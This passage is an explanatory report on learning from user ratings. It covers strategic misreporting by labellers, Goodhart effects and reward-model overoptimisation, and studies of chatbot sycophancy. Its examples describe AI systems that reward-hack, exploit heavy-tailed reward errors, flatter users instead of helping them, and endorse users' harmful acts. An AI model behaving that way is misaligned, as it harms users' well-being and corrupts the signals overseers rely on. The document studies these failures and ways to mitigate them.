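Now Dana answers as if she also disliked warmth, with a weight of −1. A seems worth nothing to her because its warmth cancels out its brevity, so its apparent total falls to 0.5, while B's stays at 0.75. The system switches to B, and Dana's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while Eli gets nothing.

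The loss can be much larger. Suppose ten labellers each value only accuracy, with a weight of 1, and an eleventh values only mentions of a certain brand, also with a weight of 1. Reply A scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Reply B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on mentioning the brand, and 1 on emojis, which nobody cares about. A is worth 9.9 in total and B only 0.01. But if the system allows weights of up to 10 and the eleventh labeller claims to value emojis with a weight of 10, B appears to be worth 10 and wins. The group then loses nearly all the value A would have provided, while the eleventh labeller gains only 0.01.

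Labellers can express a weight only by comparing replies. In the standard model, a person who gives accuracy a weight of 1 picks a reply that is one unit more accurate about 73% of the time, because other things sway her or she makes mistakes. A weight of 10 would raise this to more than 99.99%. The eleventh labeller can therefore exaggerate a preference for emojis by always choosing the reply with more of them, while the honest labellers' less consistent choices count as a weak preference.

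This example follows Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof but uses rounder numbers. It depends on ten people whose weights add up to only the maximum that one person may claim. If each of them had a weight of 5, the emoji trick would fail. The proof also concerns one particular research method for combining diverse preferences, not the pooled reward model behind most chatbots. It still suggests limiting how strong a preference the system will attribute to one person, as a simple precaution.

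### What it costs to rule out lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that strategyproof methods, under which no one gains by lying, cannot in general guarantee good results. With $k$ labellers, any such method achieves in the worst case at most $1/k$ of the best possible total value, no matter how many comparisons it collects.

An example from their proof shows where the loss comes from. Ten labellers each value a different favourite reply at 1, the same second choice at just under 1, and every other reply at almost nothing. The second choice has a total value of nearly 10, whereas each favourite has a total value of about 1.

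The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections, shows that when at least three options can win, a voting rule without random choices is strategyproof only if one fixed voter always decides. Such a rule would choose that voter's favourite and lose nine tenths of the value. Random choice barely helps, because a rule that picks a labeller at random and follows her wishes would still choose one person's favourite. The rule could instead limit the vote to two replies fixed in advance, but if there are many replies, those two will probably not include the shared choice.

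This is a worst case, and the loss is small when people mostly agree. If nine of the ten labellers loved the same reply, picking one of the ten at random to decide would usually work well. Strategyproofness is a demanding standard, because it requires that lying never help a labeller, whatever the others say. A designer might accept a rule under which lying occasionally helps a little.

The median avoided this problem for Ann, Bob and Carla because each of them liked an option less the further it was from their favorite. The theorem applies when people may rank the options in any order, as they can with replies that differ in many ways.

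### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that makes lying nearly useless under extra assumptions. It works as follows:

1. The system estimates each labeller's weights from her comparisons, along with a range of weights that her answers can't rule out.
2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across labellers. Since each labeller's weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
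3. It judges each way of behaving by the least favourable medians in that range, and chooses the behaviour that does best on this cautious test.

In a method called the pessimistic median, the median limits what one person can achieve by exaggerating, and the pessimism keeps the system from relying on preferences it has little evidence about.

The crucial assumption is that the system can adjust each feature independently. In the example with Dana and Eli, the system would have to be able to give a reply as brief as B and as warm as A. Both would prefer that reply, and without a trade-off between brevity and warmth, Dana would have no reason to lie. The assumption may be reasonable for the time and font of a message, but not for its length and level of detail.

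The method also assumes that the value of a reply is a weighted sum of known features. Someone with a positive weight on talkativeness always wants more of it, so the model can't represent Bob, who wants a talkativeness of 4, unless the designers add a feature that measures distance from 4. With perfect information and an odd number of labellers, the method reduces to a majority vote on each feature, so if most people want more warmth, the assistant becomes as warm as it can be.

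Since the system has to estimate people's weights, some incentive to lie remains. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, the most a labeller can expect to gain from lying is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The limit also requires each labeller to judge a wide range of replies, including bad ones that an ordinary training run might never show her. Otherwise she could lie to push the system toward behaviour where it has little evidence of her real wishes.

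Ignoring logarithmic terms, the average value lost per labeller, compared with the ideal behaviour, is at most about

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + C_2\,c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $c$ is larger when the comparisons tell the system less about the best behaviour. The first term falls as more people take part, because the median of their weights gets closer to the average. The second term rises with the number of people. To keep it constant while going from 10 labellers to 100, the company would need 100 times as many comparisons from each of them. The formula is only an upper limit, so real losses might be much smaller.

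The median approaches the average only if people's weights are spread fairly evenly around it. If 60% of users mildly dislike spoken messages, with a weight of −1, and 40% depend on them, with a weight of 5, the average weight is 1.4 but the median is −1. The method would switch the messages off even with more labellers, just as the simple median failed to account for Carla's blindness.

These results are theorems about idealised labellers. They are most useful as a guide to which features of a system invite lying.

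### Checking answers against facts

The median also ignores how well informed people are. Hao and Duan study platforms that repeatedly collect answers from the same workers, and propose giving more influence to those who turn out to be right. In one of their examples, a navigation service asks people whether a road is congested. Each worker reports how likely a given statement is to be correct, and the service trains a language model on a weighted average of the reports. Road sensors later show whether the statement was correct, and the service adjusts each worker's weight according to her accuracy.

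Workers may exaggerate to gain influence. Hao and Duan mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain so that their forecasts count for more. Under a suitable scoring rule, a worker who exaggerates can expect to lose influence later. Suppose a worker believes there is a 70% chance of congestion, and the system reduces the weight it gives her reports in proportion to her squared error. If she reports 70%, her expected error is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. If she reports 100%, it is 0.30.

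Hao and Duan prove that workers do best by answering honestly under their weighting rule. They compare methods by regret, which is the total extra loss compared with relying on the most accurate worker from the start. Their method's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, while the median's can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that would be 100 versus 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. The median falls behind even when everyone is honest, because it never gives more weight to workers who have been more accurate.

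No sensor can measure how good someone's evening was, and two users who give different ratings can both be right. A system that treated disagreement as error would give less weight to users whose evenings are unlike everyone else's.

### Checking answers against each other

When nobody can check the truth, a company can use peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Suppose two diners eat the same dish at a restaurant. The dish is equally likely to be good or bad, and each diner has an 80% chance of liking it if it's good and a 20% chance if it's bad. A diner who liked it should conclude that it was probably good, and that there is a 68% chance the other diner liked it too. If she disliked it, that chance is 32%.

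The restaurant turns her answer into one of these two predictions and rewards her according to how well the prediction matches the other diner's answer. If she liked the dish, the prediction's expected squared error is about 0.22 if she says so and 0.35 if she lies. Honesty therefore earns her more, as long as she expects the other diner to be honest. But if she expects everyone to say they liked the food, she earns more by saying so too, so the method can also reward people for all giving the same uninformative answer.

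The Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It gives a high score to answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of respondents say they are lonely and the typical prediction was 20%, "lonely" scores $\ln(30/20) \approx 0.41$, while "not lonely" scores $\ln(70/80) \approx -0.13$. The method also rewards accurate predictions. It relies on people's tendency to treat their own experience as evidence about others. A lonely person will usually expect loneliness to be more common than the typical prediction, so she expects "lonely" to score well. Honesty is therefore her best strategy if others are honest too.

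Both methods work only if one person's experience helps predict another's. This holds for diners rating the same dish, but hardly for users reporting a headache. Suppose one user having a bad evening raises the chance that another did from 20% to 22%, perhaps because of the weather. With the squared-error rule, the expected reward for honesty is the square of the difference between the two predictions. That is $0.36^2 \approx 0.13$ for the diners but only $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ for the users, so the company would have to pay about 300 times as much to create the same incentive.

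The payment also has to outweigh what the user gains from a false answer, such as a morning without reminders, and the company doesn't know how much that is worth to her. The truth serum adds a second question every evening, which would annoy people and probably lower response rates. It could also give someone fewer points for admitting to a bad day if bad days were rarer than people had predicted, which would be unkind to someone already struggling.

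These methods could work better for questions about something users share. If thousands of people receive the same message, one user's opinion that it was too long is some evidence of what the others will think.

### Users who train their own recommendations

People already try to steer systems that learn from their behaviour. Someone who likes both jazz and chart hits might skip a hit she would have enjoyed so that the music app offers her more jazz. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes earlier work by Haupt and colleagues, which found that strategic users exaggerate what sets them apart from people with other tastes. Shirali cites that study and an experiment by Cen and colleagues, on people who adapt their behaviour to shape later recommendations, as evidence that this happens in practice. Skipping a song is different from rating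 one's mood, so these studies don't show how often people would do the same with a daily question.

Strategic behaviour of this kind can improve a system. Shirali models an app that optimises for listening time. A user decides deliberately whether to start listening, but then listens on impulse, so she may spend a long time on music that isn't what she wanted. In one of his examples, she wants calm music while she works, but her favourite singer is hard to turn off. If she always accepts the singer, the app will learn to keep offering more of the same.

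Let each calm session be worth $r_b$ to her and each session with the singer $r_a$, which is smaller. Suppose that the app offers the singer by default because many other users really want her, and that one refusal is enough to show the app that this user is different. Refusing costs her $r_a$ today but gets her $r_b$ from the next session on. If she values each session at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before it, she should refuse when

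$$\frac{\gamma\, r_b}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

or, in terms of how many sessions ahead she effectively looks,

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

If a calm session is worth 10 and a session with the singer 6, she needs to look just over 2.5 sessions ahead. If the singer is worth 9, she needs to look more than 10 sessions ahead. Someone less patient will keep accepting the singer, and the app will in effect train her instead of being trained by her. The same could happen with a therapy chatbot. Shirali suggests that one that mostly offers validation might keep people talking longer while delaying their progress.

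The user gives the app a misleading signal about her short-term enjoyment when she refuses a session she would have enjoyed, but her refusal steers it toward what she wants overall. If the company noticed such refusals and "corrected" for them, it would undo that steering and make her worse off.

Shirali also finds that a small, mildly annoying button can help. Suppose pressing it lowers her utility by 0.5, and she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. She can then press the button and still accept half of the sessions with the singer, because pressing it shows the app what she wants. When the singer is worth 9, she has to look only 6 sessions ahead instead of 10. The app has some reason to believe her, since users who are happy with the singer have no reason to put up with the annoyance.

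The model makes the generous assumptions that users know what each session is worth to them and that the app has perfect information about their strategies. Real users may not know why the app keeps offering them the singer, let alone how many refusals it would take to stop it.

The evening assistant could offer a similar button, labelled "I enjoyed this, but I want less of it". A user who meant to go to bed but spent an hour laughing at the assistant's jokes could press it and still honestly rate her evening an 8.

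## Why optimising a self-report measure weakens it

Even if every user of the evening assistant answers honestly and nobody tries to steer it, the company can make its ratings a weaker measure just by acting on them. The more behaviours the software compares, the more likely it is that the top-rated one ranks first because of something other than how good people's days were.

To work out how large this effect is, write the rating that follows a behaviour as

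$$R = W + E$$

where $W$ is the well-being that the question is meant to capture and $E$ is everything else that moves the answer, such as the weather or a joke just before the question. For convenience, measure all three from the average behaviour, so that an average behaviour scores 0.

An error that is the same for every behaviour, such as a shared drift in how people use the scale, does no harm, because the best behaviour still scores highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes this point about scoring systems in general. Errors do harm when they favour some behaviours over others.

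### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose that $W$ and $E$ are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. To find out how much of a high rating is well-being, look for a number $k$ that makes $W - kR$ uncorrelated with $R$:

$$\mathrm{cov}(W - kR,\; R) = \mathrm{var}(W) - k\,[\mathrm{var}(W) + \mathrm{var}(E)] = 0$$

When two variables are jointly normal and uncorrelated, they are independent. So $W - kR$ averages zero whatever the rating is, and the average well-being behind a rating of $R$ is

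$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid R] = R \times \frac{\mathrm{var}(W)}{\mathrm{var}(W) + \mathrm{var}(E)}$$

If both variances are 1, on average half of a high rating is well-being and half is error. Suppose the company tries 100 behaviours and keeps the one with the highest rating. Ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. That behaviour's expected rating is therefore about 3.55, but its expected well-being is about 1.77.

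The selection still worked, since the winner is much better than an average behaviour. The company overestimates how much better, and it can correct for this by halving the rating, though halving every rating doesn't change which behaviour wins. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of AI agents, calls this kind of overestimation the easiest Goodhart effect to beat, because ordinary statistics can handle it.

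To choose better, the company needs to reduce the error. If it averages four evenings' ratings for each behaviour and the errors are independent from one evening to the next, the variance of $E$ falls to a quarter, and the winner's expected well-being rises from 1.77 to 2.24. Averaging reduces the error from bad weather or a chance argument with a sister, but not from a funny video that the assistant shows before every question, because that error recurs each evening.

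### When a few errors are very large

If errors are normally distributed, one that is ten standard deviations from the mean practically never happens. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme errors are still rare but happen often enough to matter when software searches through many candidates.

Suppose that ratings contain no error, except that one behaviour in 1,000 involves a trick that adds 10 points to its rating. The table compares the winner's expected well-being in this case with the earlier one, where every rating contained a normally distributed error with a variance of 1.

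| Behaviours compared | Well-being of the winner, normal errors | Well-being of the winner, rare tricks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.51 |

In ordinary data, the rating with rare tricks correlates more strongly with well-being (0.95) than the rating with normal errors does (0.71). It also does better in a small search. But with 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one involves a trick, and such a candidate is selected almost regardless of how it affects the user.

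Well-being recovers a little at 10,000 because the software then has about ten tricks to choose from and picks the one with the best effect on users. This happens only because every trick adds the same 10 points. If a wider search kept finding tricks that added more points, well-being would not recover. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting ever higher scores eventually yields no more true value than picking at random.

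A higher score can predict a worse result. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows this for errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose a rating is the sum of well-being and error, and two behaviours both have ratings of at least 10. The first has a well-being of 1, so its error is at least 9. The second has a well-being of 0, so its error is at least 10. Under a power law, the average amount by which an error exceeds a threshold is proportional to the threshold. If that amount is half the threshold, the expected rating is 1 + 9 + 4.5 = 14.5 for the better behaviour and 0 + 10 + 5 = 15 for the worse one.

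For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how strictly one can safely select. If a measure correlates at 0.99 with the goal, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Daily mood ratings have correlations far below that, although their errors may well have lighter tails.

On a scale from 1 to 10, no answer can be more than 9 points too high. A reward model's scores may have no such limit. Its training fixes only the differences between scores, so it could give an odd reply 50 when ordinary replies get 2. The company could cap the predictions to rule out the worst case, but a cap can also hide real extremes. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. They also tested two publicly available reward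 models and found scores consistent with light tails, though they could examine only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

A bounded score can still rank the worst option first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies. The model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their reward scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Choosing the highest-scoring of four samples raises average true quality from 0.74 to 0.84, because the choice is usually the first reply. Choosing from 100 samples lowers it to 0.47, because the third reply, which scores highest, is among them 87% of the time.

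### When the system influences the error

So far the software has only picked among behaviours whose errors were a matter of chance. An assistant that writes its own messages can also create errors. Suppose that it spends a share $x$ of its effort on helping the user and the rest on flattering her. Helping improves both her day and her rating. Flattery raises her rating even more but leaves her worse off, perhaps because she stops asking friends for honest advice:

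$$R = x + 1.5\,(1-x)$$

$$W = x - 0.5\,(1-x)$$

An assistant that only helps gets a rating of 1 and produces a well-being of 1, while one that only flatters gets a rating of 1.5 and produces a well-being of −0.5. Software that maximises the rating will therefore select pure flattery.

This problem doesn't depend on luck or heavy tails, and more data wouldn't fix it. A company that averaged a million honest ratings would correctly find that users rate the flattering system higher.

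The selection formula can be extended to cover this case. If $c$ is the covariance between $W$ and $E$, the average well-being behind a rating changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(W) + c}{\mathrm{var}(W) + \mathrm{var}(E) + 2c}$$

for each extra point. With $c = 0$ this is the earlier formula. In the flattery example it is −3, since moving from helping to flattery raises the rating by 0.5 and lowers well-being by 1.5. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study normally distributed goals and errors, and show that this reversal can't happen if the goal varies more than the error. In that case the rating becomes less and less informative among the top scorers, but well-being keeps rising, which they call a benign Goodhart effect. The flattery example breaks their condition because the error varies more than well-being does.

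The system can also change what people say they want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate an app that keeps asking a user whether she would like its recommendations to move up or down a scale. Her answers depend partly on her lasting taste and partly on what the app has already shown her. The designers test 100,000 versions of the app on a simulated user but underestimate how much past recommendations sway her. Across these versions, the test score and the true score have a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best test score has a true score of only 986, while the highest true score is 56,539. The simulation is deliberately crude, but it shows how a measure can correlate well with the true score and still fail once the system influences the answers.

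Something similar has happened in language-model training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Because apologies earned high scores, the language model came to apologise persistently, and the training run collapsed.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's widely used classification of four ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target. The table applies the classification to the evening assistant.

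| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing high errors | The best of 100 behaviours turns out half as good as its rating | More ratings per behaviour |
| Extremal | The measure and the goal are related differently at the extremes | A trick that no ordinary behaviour uses adds 10 points | A less intensive search |
| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other | Users write more on good days, so the assistant coaxes them into writing more | Experiments that change the behaviour and check the goal separately |
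| Adversarial | Someone games the measure | A user gives false 4s to get her reminders cleared | Removing the reason to give false answers |

The types of Goodhart effect can overlap. Flattery is mainly a causal problem, because it raises the rating without improving the user's day. It can also become extremal if a little praise cheers people up but a lot harms them. If a capable system worked out how users answer the question and flattered them to get higher ratings, many researchers would call the problem adversarial, even if every user answered honestly.

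### How the true score rises and then falls

By 2022, researchers had often seen hard optimisation backfire, but they had seldom measured it carefully because that takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained and tested smaller reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

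They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ replies and the smaller reward model picks one, as in the examples above. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself.

To measure how far each method moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model produces reply $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the optimised one with probability $\pi(y)$, the divergence is

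$$K = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the new model gives more replies that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-$n$ selection they used $K = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.19 for the better of two replies and 3.6 for the best of 100.

With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold score followed two simple curves:

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad G_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

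In each curve, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline, and their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, which means choosing from about 1,400 replies. Beyond that, the smaller reward model's score tends to keep rising while the gold score falls.

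Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data for up to 1,000 replies, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher peaks, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation and peaked at almost the same distance.

One of their examples illustrates the decline. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten replies, the smaller reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, well above the sponge, but the gold model scored the tornado much lower than the sponge. Out of 30,000, the smaller model's highest-scoring reply was about a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. Individual questions don't follow the average curve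 closely, and a gold model is an imperfect substitute for a person.

Gao and colleagues attribute the later decline mainly to extremal effects. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. They did not expect the models of the time to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

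Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods well, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less well established than the rise and fall.

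These experiments tested how well a reward model predicts ratings under optimisation. If people rate flattery highly, well-being could start to fall earlier, while the reward model still predicts ratings accurately. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ratings can also diverge from what they are meant to measure, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

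### Why the decline can come suddenly

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. The flattery example illustrates their idea if the assistant starts out idle and can increase both kinds of effort. Let $h$ be its effort on helping and $f$ its effort on flattery, with a total of at most 1:

$$R = h + 1.5f \qquad\qquad W = h - 0.5f$$

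Software that raises the rating as quickly as possible increases $h$ and $f$ in the ratio 1 to 1.5. Well-being rises too, because the help outweighs the harm from the flattery. When the assistant reaches full effort, $h$ is 0.4 and $f$ is 0.6, the rating is 1.3 and well-being is 0.1. From then on, it can raise the rating only by replacing help with flattery. By the time the rating reaches 1.5, well-being has fallen to −0.5.

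The measure is equally flawed throughout optimisation. The flaw does little harm while the assistant has effort to spare, but once the assistant has none, each further gain in the rating reduces well-being. A company that checked only early versions of the assistant would find that ratings and well-being rose together.

We can draw a reward as an arrow pointing in the direction that increases it fastest. If the arrows for the rating and for well-being are less than 90 degrees apart, early optimisation improves both. When the system hits a limit on what it can do, it has to turn to keep raising the rating, and the new direction may reduce well-being. The arrows in this example are 83 degrees apart, so the rating is a very poor measure of well-being, but smaller angles can cause the same problem when the limits are unfavourable.

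Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, and paired true rewards with proxies that differed from them to varying degrees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the worlds and rewards they chose, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot or mood app would fail.

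### When over-optimisation does little harm

Wahi summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that identifies four ways the true score can change when replies are selected using an imperfect proxy: it can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then improve. It can also stay flat while the proxy rises. In an earlier case that Wahi reports, new instructions for an AI system raised the share of its explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, because they made the system copy the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system became no more precise at finding defects.

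The harm from optimising a measure depends partly on which behaviours it scores wrongly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, in a common kind of reinforcement learning, some errors hardly matter, such as those on replies that the model almost never produces at the start. Others can even speed up learning. If mediocre replies get scores that are too low, the model moves away from them sooner and may find good ones faster. An evening question that led to low scores for mildly pleasant chat could therefore do less damage than one that led to inflated scores for flattery. But a trick that the model rarely produces at the start becomes dangerous if a more intensive search can find it.

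The amount of data also affects how far one can safely optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a system that learns from $M$ comparisons and can move a distance $K$ from its starting point. Leaving out constants, the best achievable gain in true reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \ln M\}}$$

Once the distance $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, moving further brings no more true improvement and risks over-optimisation. A million comparisons therefore support only about twice the distance that a thousand do.

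They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller reward models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score rose with the square root of $\ln M$, as predicted, although $\ln M$ itself fitted about as well in some tests. Under both fits, each additional comparison helped less than the one before. In the simplest version of the formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The experiments used no human raters, and the theory assumes that comparisons reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. That assumption fails if people consistently prefer flattery, and collecting more of their comparisons would only confirm the preference.

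### Stopping early and staying close

If well-being rises and then falls during training, the company can try to stop near the peak. The ratings keep rising, so it needs a measure that isn't used in training to find the peak. For example, it could interview a sample of users each month and stop training when their accounts get worse. Choosing the best of 20 versions by interview results also slightly favours versions whose interviews overstate well-being, but this selection is far weaker than training on the ratings.

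Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't need a held-out measure. The designers estimate the largest possible angle $\theta$ between the proxy and the true reward. They stop training when the gain in the proxy per unit of change in behaviour falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the flattery example, with $\theta$ set to the correct 83 degrees, the threshold is 1.79. The rating rises at a rate of 1.80 until the assistant reaches full effort and at 0.35 afterwards, so training stops at full effort, before well-being falls.

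Even so, well-being at that point is only 0.1, compared with 1 for pure helping. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule always prevented the decline but reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the type and size of the simulated world. It also relies on an accurate estimate of $\theta$. If a company trusted its ratings and assumed an angle of at most 10 degrees, it would set the threshold at 0.31, and the assistant would continue to pure flattery.

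Developers more often limit how far the model can move from its starting point. They usually subtract a penalty proportional to $K$ from the reward, or adjust the penalty to keep $K$ near a target. This bounds the damage under certain conditions. If the starting model's behaviours have normally distributed well-being with standard deviation $\sigma$, a standard inequality that Aouad and colleagues use shows that, for any positive number $t$, the average gain is at most

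$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

Setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives the tightest limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The same argument applied to $-W$ gives the same limit on the average loss. At $K = 0.5$, average well-being can't fall by more than one standard deviation, however misleading the ratings are.

A limit of this kind doesn't change what the software is trained to increase. Suppose the company starts with an assistant that only helps, and lets training shift at most a fifth of its effort. The rating rises from 1 to 1.1 and well-being falls from 1 to 0.7. That is much better than the −0.5 reached when all the effort shifts, but the assistant has still moved as far in the wrong direction as the limit allowed. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score reached at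 a given KL distance. They cautioned that this could depend heavily on their training settings.

When a reward model's errors have heavy tails, even a tight limit on a model's distance from its starting point may not prevent reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues prove that the model can then get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to that point. Suppose a fault in the reward model gives one reply in a million a score of 10,000. A chatbot that gave this reply once in 1,000 times would raise its average score by about 10, at a distance of only 0.006, which is far less than the distance from choosing the better of two replies. If scores ran from 1 to 10, the same change could raise the average by at most 0.009. Limiting the distance and capping the reward model's scores therefore works better than limiting the distance alone.

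Developers can also collect fresh ratings during training, so that the reward model learns about the replies the chatbot now produces. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an improvement of $\beta d \ln k$ in the final gold score. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances add up. Going from one stage to two then helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Fresh ratings correct the reward model's mistakes about what people will say, but if people still give flattery 1.5 and help 1, the new reward model will also learn to score flattery higher.

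To repair the measure, the company has to change those two numbers. It might wait until the next morning to ask about the day, when the pleasure of a compliment has faded but the benefit of a solved problem remains. If flattery then adds 0.5 to the rating instead of 1.5, the rating becomes $x + 0.5(1-x)$, and software that maximises it will choose pure helping. The new rating would still overstate flattery's true value of −0.5, but in this example the software will choose pure helping as long as flattery adds less than 1.

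## How chatbots trained on user ratings learn to please

The flattering assistant in the previous section won because the example assumed that users rate flattery above help. Researchers have tested this assumption on chatbot users. They call the assistant's behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

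In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several that anyone can download. The researchers used another language model to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' average rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. The human advice came from newspaper-style columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in a preprint with the same title.

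A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. A third test used 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

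The 47% figure counts only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model took a clear position on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it openly endorsed only about a tenth of the full set. It took a clear position on 885 of the 3,027 general advice questions. However, the researchers found that people often read a neutral reply as approval. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current chatbots.

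### People preferred the chatbot that agreed with them

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels where the Reddit forum had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of what participants had done.

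The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable version compared with the critical one, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Would ask again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
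| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

A company that tuned its chatbot on either of the last two columns would make the chatbot more agreeable and its users less willing to apologise. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. After critical advice, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after agreeable advice. The letters are closer to real behaviour than a rating of willingness, although nobody had to send them.

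An agreeable chatbot could change a user's view of an argument within a few messages. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) describes a man who had argued with his partner about talking to his ex-girlfriend. He first admitted that he might have been playing down his partner's feelings, but after a short conversation with the chatbot he decided that his partner was in the wrong.

Some obvious remedies didn't work. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI system lowered their opinion of it but didn't make it less persuasive, and neither did using a neutral, machine-like tone instead of a warm one. Asking raters whether a chatbot is fair might not help either, because participants often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "honest".

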